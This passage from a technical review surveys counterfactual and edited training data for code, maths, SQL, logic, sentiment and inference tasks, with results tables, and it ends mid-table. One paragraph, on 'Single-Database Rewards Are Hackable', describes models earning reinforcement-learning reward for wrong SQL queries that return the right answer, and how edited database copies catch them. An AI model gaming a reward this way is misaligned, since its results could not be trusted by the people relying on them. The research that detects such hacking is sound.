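Claude Sonnet 4 drafted templates for the functions and blocks of code to fill them, and the researchers checked these by hand. Software then varied the blocks, operators and numbers to produce four families:

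- *If-else* functions with at most one level of nesting, for training and testing.
- Longer *if-else* functions with deeper nesting, for testing only.
- Functions with three hidden values and simple *for* loops, for testing only.
- Functions with *while* loops, for testing only.

Another test used everyday word problems. In one, the bill for an office party includes an unstated service fee, which the solver has to work out from the total before changing the order. A computational graph behind each story gives the correct answer.

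These questions differ from ordinary counterfactually augmented data (CAD) because each example includes both the original run and the changed run. The model has to calculate what the change does, whereas a classifier trained on CAD has to infer what matters from two labels.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same task

Vashishtha and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on the simple *if-else* functions in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated worked solutions by a larger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions and received a reward when the final set of answers was exactly right. The table gives exact-match rates in per cent for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models trained, and for the reasoning model.

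| Model | Simple if-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, fine-tuning | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 7B, untrained | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| 7B, fine-tuning | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
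| 32B model that wrote the solutions | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |

The 1.5B model gives the clearest evidence that the two methods generalise differently. Fine-tuning was more than twice as accurate as reinforcement learning on functions like those in training, but reinforcement learning did better on all three unfamiliar families.

The paper's abstract reports that fine-tuning reduces accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but for code this happens only on *while* loops and only in the two larger models. Fine-tuning helped at every model size on longer functions and on functions with three hidden values. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the 7B model's score on *while* loops, but only to 8.1%, compared with 63.1% for the 32B model.

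On the word problems, reinforcement learning on code alone raised accuracy at all three sizes, and fine-tuning on code did not transfer.

To see why, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini give the models' written reasoning two ratings, one for following the three steps in order and one for calculating correctly. The models trained by reinforcement learning got the highest ratings for following the steps in every family. Many of their remaining errors on the hardest functions were calculation mistakes. On unfamiliar functions, the fine-tuned models often stopped inferring r and instead tried every possible value, assumed one, or split the problem into needless cases.

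These ratings suggest that the models learned to infer hidden values, but they were not compared with models trained on the same functions with r revealed. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from practice at running code.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found a similar weakness in fine-tuning. The model's task was to find a case that meets a theorem's remaining hypotheses but breaks its conclusion. Fine-tuning taught the model the answer format, which it had omitted in 55% of its attempts, but also increased from 1% to 31% the share of answers that met the hypotheses and wrongly asserted that the conclusion still held. With reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were correct.

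### Editing a problem's equations

*Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* (2024) edits maths problems and writes them back in words. The starting problems come from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The pipeline expresses each problem as a goal and a list of constraints in SMT-LIB, a notation that automatic solvers can read.

Some edits simplify the problem by expanding expressions, substituting known values or eliminating variables. Others make it harder by adding operations or constraints. Random additions often leave a problem without a solution, as in this example, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers:

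a(b + c) = 152, b(c + a) = 162, c(a + b) = 170

The original answer is 8, 9 and 10. Changing 152 to 153 would leave no whole-number answer, because the three left-hand sides always add up to an even number. The pipeline therefore adds new unknowns along with the new operations. It sets some of them at random and uses the solver to find values for the rest that keep the problem solvable. Here it adds d = 114 to the left-hand side of the first equation and subtracts e = 36 from the left-hand side of the second. The new problem gives only the sum of d and e, which is 150, and their difference, which is 78. Its answer is a = 1, b = 33 and c = 5.

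GPT-4 turns the edited constraints into text and solves the resulting problem, and the pipeline compares its answer with the solver's. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, the answers agreed 75.6% of the time with a basic prompt and no edits, but only 41.6% of the time after edits. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised agreement on edited problems to 76.2%, and adding the constraints in ordinary notation raised it to 87.6%. The researchers chose two prompts. One has GPT-4 modify the earlier wording instead of writing the problem from scratch, and reaches 90.5% agreement. The other replaces names such as "rachel_budget" with x₁ and reaches 97.1%, but tends to produce bare equations rather than stories. At these rates, the pipeline would reject about 10% of problems from the first prompt and 3% from the second.

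Agreement is good evidence that the text is faithful, because the researchers almost never saw agreement when the wording was wrong. But disagreement is harder to interpret, since GPT-4 may have failed to solve a faithful problem. Discarding the cases of disagreement therefore removes some of the harder problems along with the badly worded ones.

The final dataset has 860,000 problems. Some of the labels don't come from a solver, because the solvers couldn't handle some of the MATH problems. GPT-4 rephrased those problems instead, and nothing verified the results.

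### Translating the text back

A round-trip check is easier for the model, which has to read the problem but not solve it. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) generated symbolic problems from grammars for 44 skills in the US school curriculum. GPT-4 wrote each one as a word problem and then translated the words back into symbols without seeing the original. The pipeline solved both symbolic versions and kept the problem if the answers matched.

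Mishra and colleagues also checked 245 problems by hand before filtering and judged 30 (12.2%) unfaithful to their symbolic form. The round-trip check rejected 25 of these and 7 faithful problems, about 13% of the sample. Of the remaining 213, 97.7% were faithful. (The paper reports 215 remaining problems but the same percentage.) These counts give a correlation of 0.78 between the check and the human verdicts, compared with 0.51 for the parser that checked Tailor's output. Stronger models probably explain part of the higher correlation, but comparing two numbers is also easier than comparing two grammatical analyses. The check can still pass a wrong translation that happens to give the right number.

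MathCAMPS includes two kinds of follow-up to a problem that the model has just solved. Counterfactual follow-ups change one constant, and the others add new information. The solver computes each new answer. Mishra and colleagues used the problems only for testing. GPT-4o solved 90% of one set of fraction problems, but only 61% when both follow-ups also had to be right. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that gets each answer right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all three right only 73% of the time.

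In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) converted GSM8K problems into Python and edited the programs in several ways, such as by changing the starting numbers, adding an irrelevant quantity or overriding an intermediate value. For most edits, GPT-4o kept the original text and added a sentence describing the edit, which limited unintended changes. GPT-4o then revised the original program to match the new text, and the revised program's output had to equal the expected answer. After these checks, people found between 0% and 6.7% of the examples faulty, depending on the type of edit.

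When an edit changes only the starting numbers, no model rewrites the text, yet 3.3% of those examples were faulty. The new numbers are pasted directly into the text, so the likely cause is a wrong program. Xu and colleagues kept only programs that gave the right answer to the original problem, but a wrong program can pass that test by luck. For example, `2 + 2` gives the right number of pens in 2 boxes of 2, but with 3 boxes it becomes `3 + 2`, which gives 5 instead of 6.

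### Database queries

The same kind of luck affects database queries, which are programs whose output depends on the data. In *SQLoom*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Part of their training data comes from editing a question and its query together.

One such edit restricts a question about the number of courses to courses with a lab section. The new query joins the table of courses with a table of sections, which produces one row per lab section. It has to count distinct courses, because counting rows would count a course with two lab sections twice. GPT-4 writes the edited question, the correct query and an incorrect query that adds the restriction but still counts rows. The two queries return the same number on a database where every course has at most one lab section. The software searches for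 a database on which they return different numbers, for example by adding sections to a course, and discards the pair if it finds none. In a round-trip check, GPT-4 also translates the correct query back into a question and compares it with the edited one.

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) addresses the same weakness in reinforcement learning, where a model can earn a reward for a wrong query that happens to return the right answer. Its pipeline edits copies of the database, for example by deleting 30% of the relevant customers, and runs the query on them too. The copies used in training exposed 401 of 420 faulty queries that the original database had missed. This rate is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the copies partly because they exposed known faulty queries.

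Other pipelines avoid rewriting the question or discarding mismatches. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) applies the same question template to an original database and an altered one, and a program derives both answers. Reusing the template leaves little new wording that could misstate the edit. These examples are only for testing. *Skeletons Matter* (2025) generates training questions from queries, then has a language model revise any query that doesn't answer its question. This keeps examples that a filter would discard, but the label again depends on a model's judgement.

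### Formal logic

For logic problems, a solver can determine whether an edit changes the answer. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited single operators in formal versions of logic problems, for example changing "or" to "and" or "less than" to "greater than". Gemini 2.5 Flash then revised only the affected sentence, using the original as a guide.

Thatikonda and colleagues tested seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on FOLIO, a set of problems in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Accuracy changed by less than 6 points when an edit left the answer the same, but six of the seven models lost 16 to 29 points when the edit changed the answer. The models still gave the original answer to 16% to 42% of these problems, which Thatikonda and colleagues take as a possible sign that the models had learned the benchmark's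 answers.

A model would also give the original answer if an edit went unrealized in the text, because that answer would still be correct. In a second dataset, about the order of objects, Qwen3-4B solved 96% of the original problems but gave the original answer to only 3.4% of those whose answer the edit was meant to change. If it solves problems with unrealized edits as well as it solves originals, at most about 4% of the edits there went unrealized. On FOLIO, the same calculation gives a limit of about 18%, so faulty rewriting could explain a good part of the effect.

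Other work edits logic to make training data. Li (2025), in *LFC-DA*, converts text into logical formulas, uses a library of rules to search for new valid formulas, and turns these into training questions. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, edit proofs. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so its training data should identify the first wrong step. Chi and Wang take a correct symbolic proof, put an error into one step, and recompute the later steps as if that step were true. For most types of error, a prover confirms that the altered step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A model then writes both proofs in words, using the same names and background, so the reward model can't use differences in authorship to tell which proof is wrong.

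Chi and Wang tested the trained scorers by having them pick the best of eight solutions to each problem. Averaged over seven logic benchmarks, the score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with a Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with a Qwen model. These results are only slightly better than those of the best scorers trained on other data, which reached 0.575 and 0.610. The training also improved the Llama model's ability to find errors in mathematics, even though it included no mathematical examples. The model's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, which is still poor.

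### Paired changes or more correct problems

*Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* reports the strongest training results. It compares its solver-based data with MetaMathQA, a dataset made by having a language model rephrase and rework the same starting problems. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 73.7% on GSM8K after training on 395,000 solver-based examples, and 67.5% after training on the same number from MetaMathQA. The scores were 85.2% and 64.1% on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and 23.4% and 21.7% on MATH.

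Better solutions and harder problems are more likely causes of these gains. The number of examples can't explain them, and pairing probably doesn't either, because the training does not contrast a problem with its edited version, and an edited problem may be several complications away from its source. GPT-4 wrote the worked solutions in the solver-based data, and the pipeline checked their final answers against the solver, whereas the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote MetaMathQA's solutions. Accuracy also kept rising as the researchers added harder levels, while the gains from MetaMathQA began to shrink at about 70,000 examples. However, each step added more data as well as harder problems, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

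Yeo and colleagues directly target problems that are hard for the student model. After the student attempts a batch, a language model revises the editing instructions to make the next batch harder. Training on data generated from 100 problems improved average performance by 8%, compared with 4% for training on the originals alone, but the comparison doesn't control for the extra problems.

An experiment that isolates the effect of pairing must keep the problems the same and vary only whether the model has to handle both members of a pair. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) uses this design for reinforcement learning on physics problems. Each problem has a twin that differs in the value of one parameter, and this difference can change the formula that applies. In one group, a program gets the full reward for solving the problem. In another, it gets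 half the reward for that and the other half only if the same program also solves the twin. Both groups see the same problems in the same order. A further group gets random rewards, which shows how much improvement comes from the training procedure itself.

In a related ablation, Fu and colleagues replaced their contrasts between correct and incorrect outputs with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points on one database benchmark and 10.3 on another. Penalising near misses therefore improved accuracy beyond what training on the correct examples alone achieved. But the ablation removed three kinds of contrast at once. Only one of them uses edited questions, and it contrasts two queries for the edited question rather than the edited question with the original.

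The most direct evidence for pairing comes from prompts rather than training. Xu and colleagues gave models worked examples before each test problem. Most models did significantly better on edited problems when the examples included both original problems and their edited versions than when they included only one kind. This benefit may not carry over to training, because a model with both versions in its prompt can compare them directly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning treats them as separate examples that may appear thousands of steps apart.

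## How structured edits compare with editing the words directly

Few of the experiments above tested structured edits against a strong alternative. People and language models can edit a text directly, without a parser, edit rules or a step that turns a structure back into sentences. A structured pipeline is worth building only if it beats these methods or does something they can't.

### What human editors achieved

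People who edit the words directly make changes that no short list of rules would contain. When workers revised film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues, one turned praise into criticism by writing that the world of Atlantis "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes and added "who are they kidding?"

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on 1,707 reviews and a revised copy of each. For comparison, they trained the same kinds on about 3,400 unedited reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a support vector machine (SVM) and BERT.

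| Test data | SVM, unedited | SVM, with edits | BERT, unedited | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Revised film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

With the edited training data, these two classifiers scored a point or two lower on ordinary film reviews but higher on text from other sources. Across the five classifiers and three outside datasets, training on the edited data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

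These comparisons use equal numbers of reviews, but the costs differ. Kaushik and colleagues had to pay for every revision, while the original dataset already contained thousands more labelled reviews. BERT trained on 19,000 of those, with no revisions, reached 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on revised ones. They reported no outside tests of that model, so it might have matched the model trained on edited data there too.

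Even human edits can be detected. BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This probably does little harm, because half of the revised reviews are positive and half are negative.

### Equal numbers and equal budgets

Sentiment may be a favourable case for edited data. William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman tested inference between sentences in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,700 original sentence pairs, on the same pairs plus Kaushik and colleagues' edits (8,300 in all), and on 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI. On MNLI, the model trained with the edits did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. When the test sentences ended with an irrelevant negation,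 the model trained with the edits did worse than even the one trained on the originals alone.

The edited set contains five versions of each original pair, so it covers far fewer situations than 8,300 separate examples would. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the edited set and 60,200 in the ordinary data. They concluded that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits if editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one.

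Edits may be cheaper than new examples, however. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, made the price part of the experiment. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a yes/no question from BoolQ, preferably so that the answer flipped, and turned 4,000 questions into 17,000. If an edited question costs a fraction r of a new one, a cluster of one original and c − 1 edits costs 1 + (c − 1)r. A budget that would pay for b new questions therefore buys

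b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

clusters. When edits cost as much as new questions (r = 1), cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets. At r = 0.6, training on clusters of four made the model about 9% more robust on Gardner and colleagues' contrast set and 4.5% better on questions from another dataset.

Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per edited question and put the typical price of a new one at $0.60, so r was about a third. The budget for 1,500 new questions then buys 750 clusters of four, or 3,000 questions. At that price they estimate gains of about 10% and 5% on the same two tests, which contain only 339 and 260 questions. The result at r = 1 suggests that most of the benefit comes from having twice as many questions. Automatic edits cost far less than human ones, but a language model can also write new examples cheaply, which pushes r back towards 1.

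### Edits that keep changing the same word

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021), human edits replaced part of the training data, so its size stayed the same. The scores below are BERT's macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the two classes.

| Task | Same dataset, unedited | Same dataset, with edits | Other dataset, unedited | Other dataset, with edits |
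|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The large gain for sexism has a drawback that the kind of edit helps explain. An editor turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". Only the gendered word differs, so training ties the label to that word alone and treats "should not commentate" as irrelevant. In Joshi and He's explanation, that phrase is a relevant feature that the model neglects. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word, and all of them went from sexist to non-sexist.

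Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, then tested the models on posts that mention gender or an identity group, some hateful and some harmless. These are BERT's error rates:

| Task and training data | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, unedited | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism, with edits | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech, unedited | 36% | 44% |
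| Hate speech, with edits | 43% | 24% |

The edits improved the models' ability to separate the two classes, because misses fell by more than false alarms rose. Requiring a higher score before flagging a post might remove some of the false alarms. But for sexism on HateCheck, a suite of deliberately difficult cases, the edits raised false alarms from 32% to 49% and lowered misses by about the same amount, from 57% to 41%.

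Hate speech was the exception. BERT's false alarms on HateCheck fell from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues point out that 55% of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, which may have taught the model not to flag sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Mixing edits that change identity words with other kinds of edits also reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering F1.

A structured pipeline could easily have the same problem. If its representation had a slot for the group under discussion, and its rules changed only that slot, a model would learn the same thing from the resulting data as from the human edits.

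### Filling in blanks

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) reduced the work for people by having a model write the edits. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user can pick one of eight kinds of change, such as negation or deletion, and mark with blanks where the text should change. From "It is great for kids", the model might produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

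Polyjuice doesn't indicate whether its edit changes the label, so crowd workers labelled every example. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% kept the original label. The workers judged between 76% and 86% of sentences fluent. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some outputs still contained the placeholder words for a blank.

Labelling took about 36 seconds per inference example, including quality control. Wu and colleagues compare this with two minutes for writing an edit by hand, a saving of 70%. (Kaushik and colleagues' own pilot figure was four minutes per sentence.)

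For natural language inference, Wu and colleagues added 1,574 examples to 20,000 ordinary ones, varying the kind they added. Accuracy on MNLI was 86.1% with more ordinary examples, 86.6% with human edits and 86.0% with Polyjuice's edits. On a test built around simple word replacements, the scores were 86.4%, 89.4% and 89.1%, in the same order. Polyjuice's edits were therefore about as useful as human ones, and both helped mainly on tests aimed at small changes.

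To get this result, Wu and colleagues had to choose what to edit. In a pilot on inference and detecting duplicate questions, random edits were no better than the same number of ordinary examples. The researchers then looked for patterns of interest, such as prepositions, and put the blanks there.

### Generating many edits and filtering them

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, removed the human labeller as well. Each example is a premise and a hypothesis, and the method changes the premise so that a chosen new label applies:

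1. A parser splits the premise into phrases.
2. GPT-3 replaces one phrase at a time, given the hypothesis and the new label. Nobody knows in advance which phrase can flip the label, so the program tries them all.
3. Simple rules discard outputs that copy the prompt, repeat too much of the hypothesis or rely on common negation words.
4. A teacher, here a strong inference model, scores the old and new pairs. The program keeps edits that greatly raise the teacher's probability for the new label.

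Crowd workers who saw only the new pairs agreed with the intended label for 83.1% of DISCO's examples and 82.6% of Kaushik and colleagues' human edits. That difference is well within the margin of error, which is around 3 points with about 500 rated examples. When the six possible label changes are weighted equally, the human edits are slightly ahead, at 82.5% to 81.9%. DISCO was better at turning contradictions into entailments (92.4% against 82.3%) and worse at producing contradictions. Other workers had already checked the human edits, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

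To compare downstream accuracy, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several training sets, including one with edits from Tailor, the semantic-role system. The table gives each model's average accuracy over ten tests of robustness and transfer, and the share of human-edited pairs on which it got both members right.

| Training data | Examples | Average of ten tests | Both members right |
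|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 75.4 | 59.1 |
| Part of SNLI + Tailor | 192,457 | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| Part of SNLI + human edits | 108,330 | 77.5 | 63.6 |
| Part of SNLI + DISCO | 165,418 | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.7 | 66.5 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 75.2 | – |

DISCO's advantage over ordinary examples can't be explained by the amount of data, since training on its 75,000 examples alone worked better than training on all of SNLI, which is seven times larger. Some of the gain may come from Chen and colleagues' choice of ambiguous starting examples, and some from the teacher model's knowledge. Human edits raised the score by 2.1 points with 8,330 examples, while DISCO raised it by 4.4 with about 65,000, so each human edit may well help more.

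Tailor's result is the most direct evidence against structured editing. Adding its data lowered accuracy on all ten tests, and the HANS score fell from 65.8% to 55.8%. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, the HANS score had risen. The share of edits probably matters a great deal, because Tailor's examples made up 48% of Chen and colleagues' training set and only 2% of Ross and colleagues'. Tailor also does not target a particular label, and Chen and colleagues did not report how often its labels were right. The experiment shows that adding many of these edits lowers accuracy, but it can't separate the effect of structured editing from the effects of the quantity and the labels.

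Larger edits can also produce useful training data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a model to rewrite film reviews more freely than a minimal edit allows. Training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. If this holds more widely, the extra rewording that comes with regeneration is less of a drawback than we would expect from the idea of a minimal pair.

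### Changes that no schema lists

All structured methods need a schema that fixes in advance what kinds of things an edit can change. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, argue that this can't work for open-ended questions, because the relevant changes differ from question to question and nobody can list them beforehand. For example, useful variations of "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" include asking about the women's team or about the captain in 1998. To think of the first, an editor has to know that the club has a women's team. An editor without such knowledge may ask who captained the club in 2050, which has no answer.

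Their method takes the changes from an encyclopaedia:

1. A question-answering system searches Wikipedia for the original question and returns several passages, each with a candidate answer. The program keeps the wrong answers, such as the captain of the reserve team.
2. A T5 model writes up to 15 questions that each wrong answer would correctly answer, given its passage.
3. Six reading models try to answer each new question, and the program keeps it if at least five give the expected answer.
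4. Of the remaining questions, the program keeps the one whose wording is closest to the original.

The method starts with an answer and then generates a question for it, so it needs no labeller. In a sample, 96% of the questions were fluent. About half of the changes replaced the subject of the question, 30% changed what it asked about that subject, and 13% made it more or less specific. Filtering reduced the share of faulty examples only from 30% to about 25%, so the six reading models evidently shared many of the same mistakes.

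The training experiment has unusually good controls. Paranjape and colleagues added 90,000 generated questions to 90,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They used the same question generator to build two control sets, one from random passages and one from the original passages, and all three generated sets had similar error rates. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when the model also receives the passage.

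| Added questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 13.7 | 50.6 | 35.9 |
| From random passages | 71.1 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 32.6 |
| From the original passage | 70.8 | 10.8 | 42.7 | 30.6 |
| Retrieval-guided | 70.2 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 42.9 |

Only the retrieval-guided questions helped on the three outside datasets. When the model had to find the passage itself, these questions also raised accuracy from 37.7% to 39.1% on Natural Questions and from 26.8% to 32.3% on TriviaQA. A quarter of the added examples were faulty, so a training set can be useful without a high rate of valid labels.

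The argument is strong against the fixed schemas of 2021. For instance, *Break, Perturb, Build* can't edit questions that take a single step to answer, such as the Richmond question. The argument is weaker against systems such as FactCG, where a language model extracts a new graph from each document. A graph of the Richmond question alone would still not mention a women's team, but a graph of the retrieved passages could, so retrieval and structured editing could work together.

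### What a structure adds

A structure records which edit the pipeline intended. Polyjuice's pilot shows why this matters, since its edits became useful for inference only once people had chosen where to make them. A prompt can offer similar control over simple properties. Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus swap the gender in biographies or remove every sign of it, and reword "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal" without using another job title. A structure probably helps more when the edit concerns how several parts fit together, such as which quantity to subtract from which.

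A structured representation can also supply the label, as in the maths pipelines, where a program computes it. DISCO depends on a teacher model that can already do the task. If the teacher mislabels an example, the filter either discards it or keeps it with the wrong label, so the data are least reliable where the teacher is weakest. Using a program avoids this problem, but no program can compute whether a post is sexist, so for such tasks a structured pipeline needs the same human or model judges as methods that edit the words directly.

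The third advantage is that researchers can sort results by type of edit. Sen and colleagues had to guess the types afterwards from word lists. Paranjape and colleagues generated questions without a schema and then parsed them, separating what a question asks ("who is the captain of X") from the thing it asks about. This let them train on 52,000 edits of just one type. They measured consistency, the accuracy on edited questions whose originals the model had answered correctly:

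| Added questions | Thing changed | Question about it changed | Human-written contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Only the thing changed | 77.6 | 59.6 | 40.5 |
| Only the question about it changed | 73.3 | 63.1 | 43.1 |
| All types (90,000) | 76.2 | 66.1 | 48.9 |

Paranjape and colleagues conclude that training on one type doesn't harm performance on the other, unlike in Joshi and He's experiments. That holds for their generated tests, but on the human-written set both single-type models did worse than the model trained without added questions, and only the model trained on the mixture did better. The mixture was also larger, which may explain some of its advantage.

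The table below summarises the approaches. The last two rows draw on the earlier sections as well.

| Approach | Source of the label | Range of changes | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editing | The editor, sometimes with a second check | Very wide, but subject to habit | About 5 minutes and $0.65 per review | Repeated tricks, such as negation |
| Filling blanks (Polyjuice) | A human labeller | Eight kinds of local change | About 36 seconds of labelling per example | Awkward text, or a label that stays the same |
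| Generating and filtering (DISCO) | The prompt, checked by a teacher model | Any replacement for one phrase | Several model requests per example | Labels that repeat the teacher's errors |
| Retrieval-guided generation | The retrieved answer | Whatever related passages contain | A search, then many generated questions | A question that its passage doesn't answer |
| Free rewriting by a current model | The prompt, checked by a model or person | Anything a prompt can describe | One or more model requests, plus checks | Off-target changes |
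| Structured editing | A program or rule where possible, otherwise a model | Whatever the schema and rules cover | Building the schema, then parsing and regeneration | Unrealized edits and off-target changes |

### The missing comparison

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that compared structured edits, token edits and free rewriting by a current model using the same starting examples and budget. Rafiuddin and colleagues found word replacement and blank-filling as unreliable as direct graph editing, but only in a preliminary exploration without a matched training test. *CoCoGEC* (2026) compares edits of short phrases with other ways of making training data for grammar correction, but none of the other methods edits a separate structure. Yeo and colleagues' two maths pipelines are still the closest to such a comparison, though they also differ in other ways.

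The older evidence doesn't fill this gap. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) includes a method that uses dependency graphs alongside prompting and blank-filling, but the graphs only help find phrases to swap. Tailor used T5-base and DISCO used the much stronger GPT-3, so we can learn little about the effect of structure by comparing them.

A decisive experiment would use one current model for all the writing and one set of starting examples. One group of training sets would come from structured edits, one from token edits and one from free rewriting, all with the same intended changes. A fourth group would contain newly written, unpaired examples, since these worked as well as edits in Huang and colleagues' study. Researchers should run the comparison once with equal spending, including spending on failed attempts and checks, and once with equal numbers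 of accepted examples, because Khashabi and colleagues' results show that the two can lead to different conclusions.

The source of the labels needs to vary separately from the editing method. In maths, the comparison could be run once with a program labelling the examples in every group and once with a model labelling them all. If structured editing did better only when it alone had the program's labels, its advantage would come from the labels rather than the edits. A second task without computable labels, such as sentiment or natural language inference, would show whether structured editing still helps there.

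People who don't know which method produced an example should judge whether its label is right and whether anything else changed, before and after filtering. Researchers should then test the trained models on ordinary test data, data from another source, and variations that specialists wrote independently of all the pipelines. The human check has to be larger than DISCO's. Researchers would need about 700 rated examples per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% valid labels, and nearly 4,000 per method to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 88% and 90%.

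## Simulations in which the right counterfactual is known

Nobody can look up what a real applicant's CV would have said if the applicant had taken a master's degree, so people who judge a counterfactual version have to rely on their own sense of what else would have changed. In a simulation, researchers write the rules by which one fact about an applicant leads to another, generate fictional applicants from those rules, and have a language model describe each one. The rules determine the correct facts after any change, so the researchers can count how often the counterfactual text states them.

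### Recovering the noise before changing anything

The rules form a structural causal model (SCM), in which each variable's noise stands for everything that affects the variable but isn't in the model. Take an invented model of employees, with years of training T, job grade G, and pay P in thousands of pounds:

T = u₁

G = T + u₂

P = 20 + 2T + 3G + u₃

Ben has 2 years of training, is on grade 5 and earns 36. Pearl's procedure for working out what Ben would have earned with 4 years of training has three steps:

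1. Recover the noise. Ben's grade is 3 higher than his training alone would give, so u₂ = 3. The pay equation without noise gives 20 + 4 + 15 = 39, so u₃ = −3.
2. Change one variable. Replace the first equation with T = 4 and leave the others alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. The grade becomes 4 + 3 = 7, and pay becomes 20 + 8 + 21 − 3 = 46.

Changing a variable can affect only its descendants. If we had raised Ben's grade to 7 instead, his training would have stayed at 2 years and his pay would have been 42.

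Now suppose we set T to 4 but draw new noise, say u₂ = 0 and u₃ = 4. We get an employee on grade 4 who earns 44. This person could exist, but isn't Ben. If we compared the two records, we would think two more years of training had lowered Ben's grade, although in the model each year raises it by one. New noise is good enough for estimating an average effect, because the random differences average out over many employees, but it doesn't work for a pair of training examples that should differ only because of the change. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that interventions alone only produce "unrelated new observations".

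### CausalSynth's loop of writing and checking

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, describe a system called CausalSynth (the title misspells the name) that turns such simulated cases into documents. One of their test models, ALARM, has 37 variables about a patient in intensive care. The system works as follows:

1. It draws the noise, computes the variables in causal order, and stores both. To make a counterfactual, it reruns the equations with the stored noise and one variable changed, so it never has to infer the noise.
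2. A language model writes a document, such as a clinical note, from a numbered list of the values. The prompt demands that each exact value appear, and has the model write a checklist first.
3. A verifier extracts the values from the document. Keyword rules read categories and numbers, and a small inference model judges free-text descriptions.
4. If any value is wrong, the language model gets a list of the mismatches and tries again, up to ten attempts in all. The system logs the cases that never succeed.

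Cheng and colleagues divided the ALARM cases into typical and atypical combinations of values by their probability under the causal model. The table gives the percentage of cases for which a document passed the check.

| Language model | Combination | First attempt | Within 3 | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Typical | 82 | 94 | 98 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Atypical | 18 | 55 | 72 | 88 |
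| Llama-3-8B | Typical | 55 | 72 | 81 | 89 |
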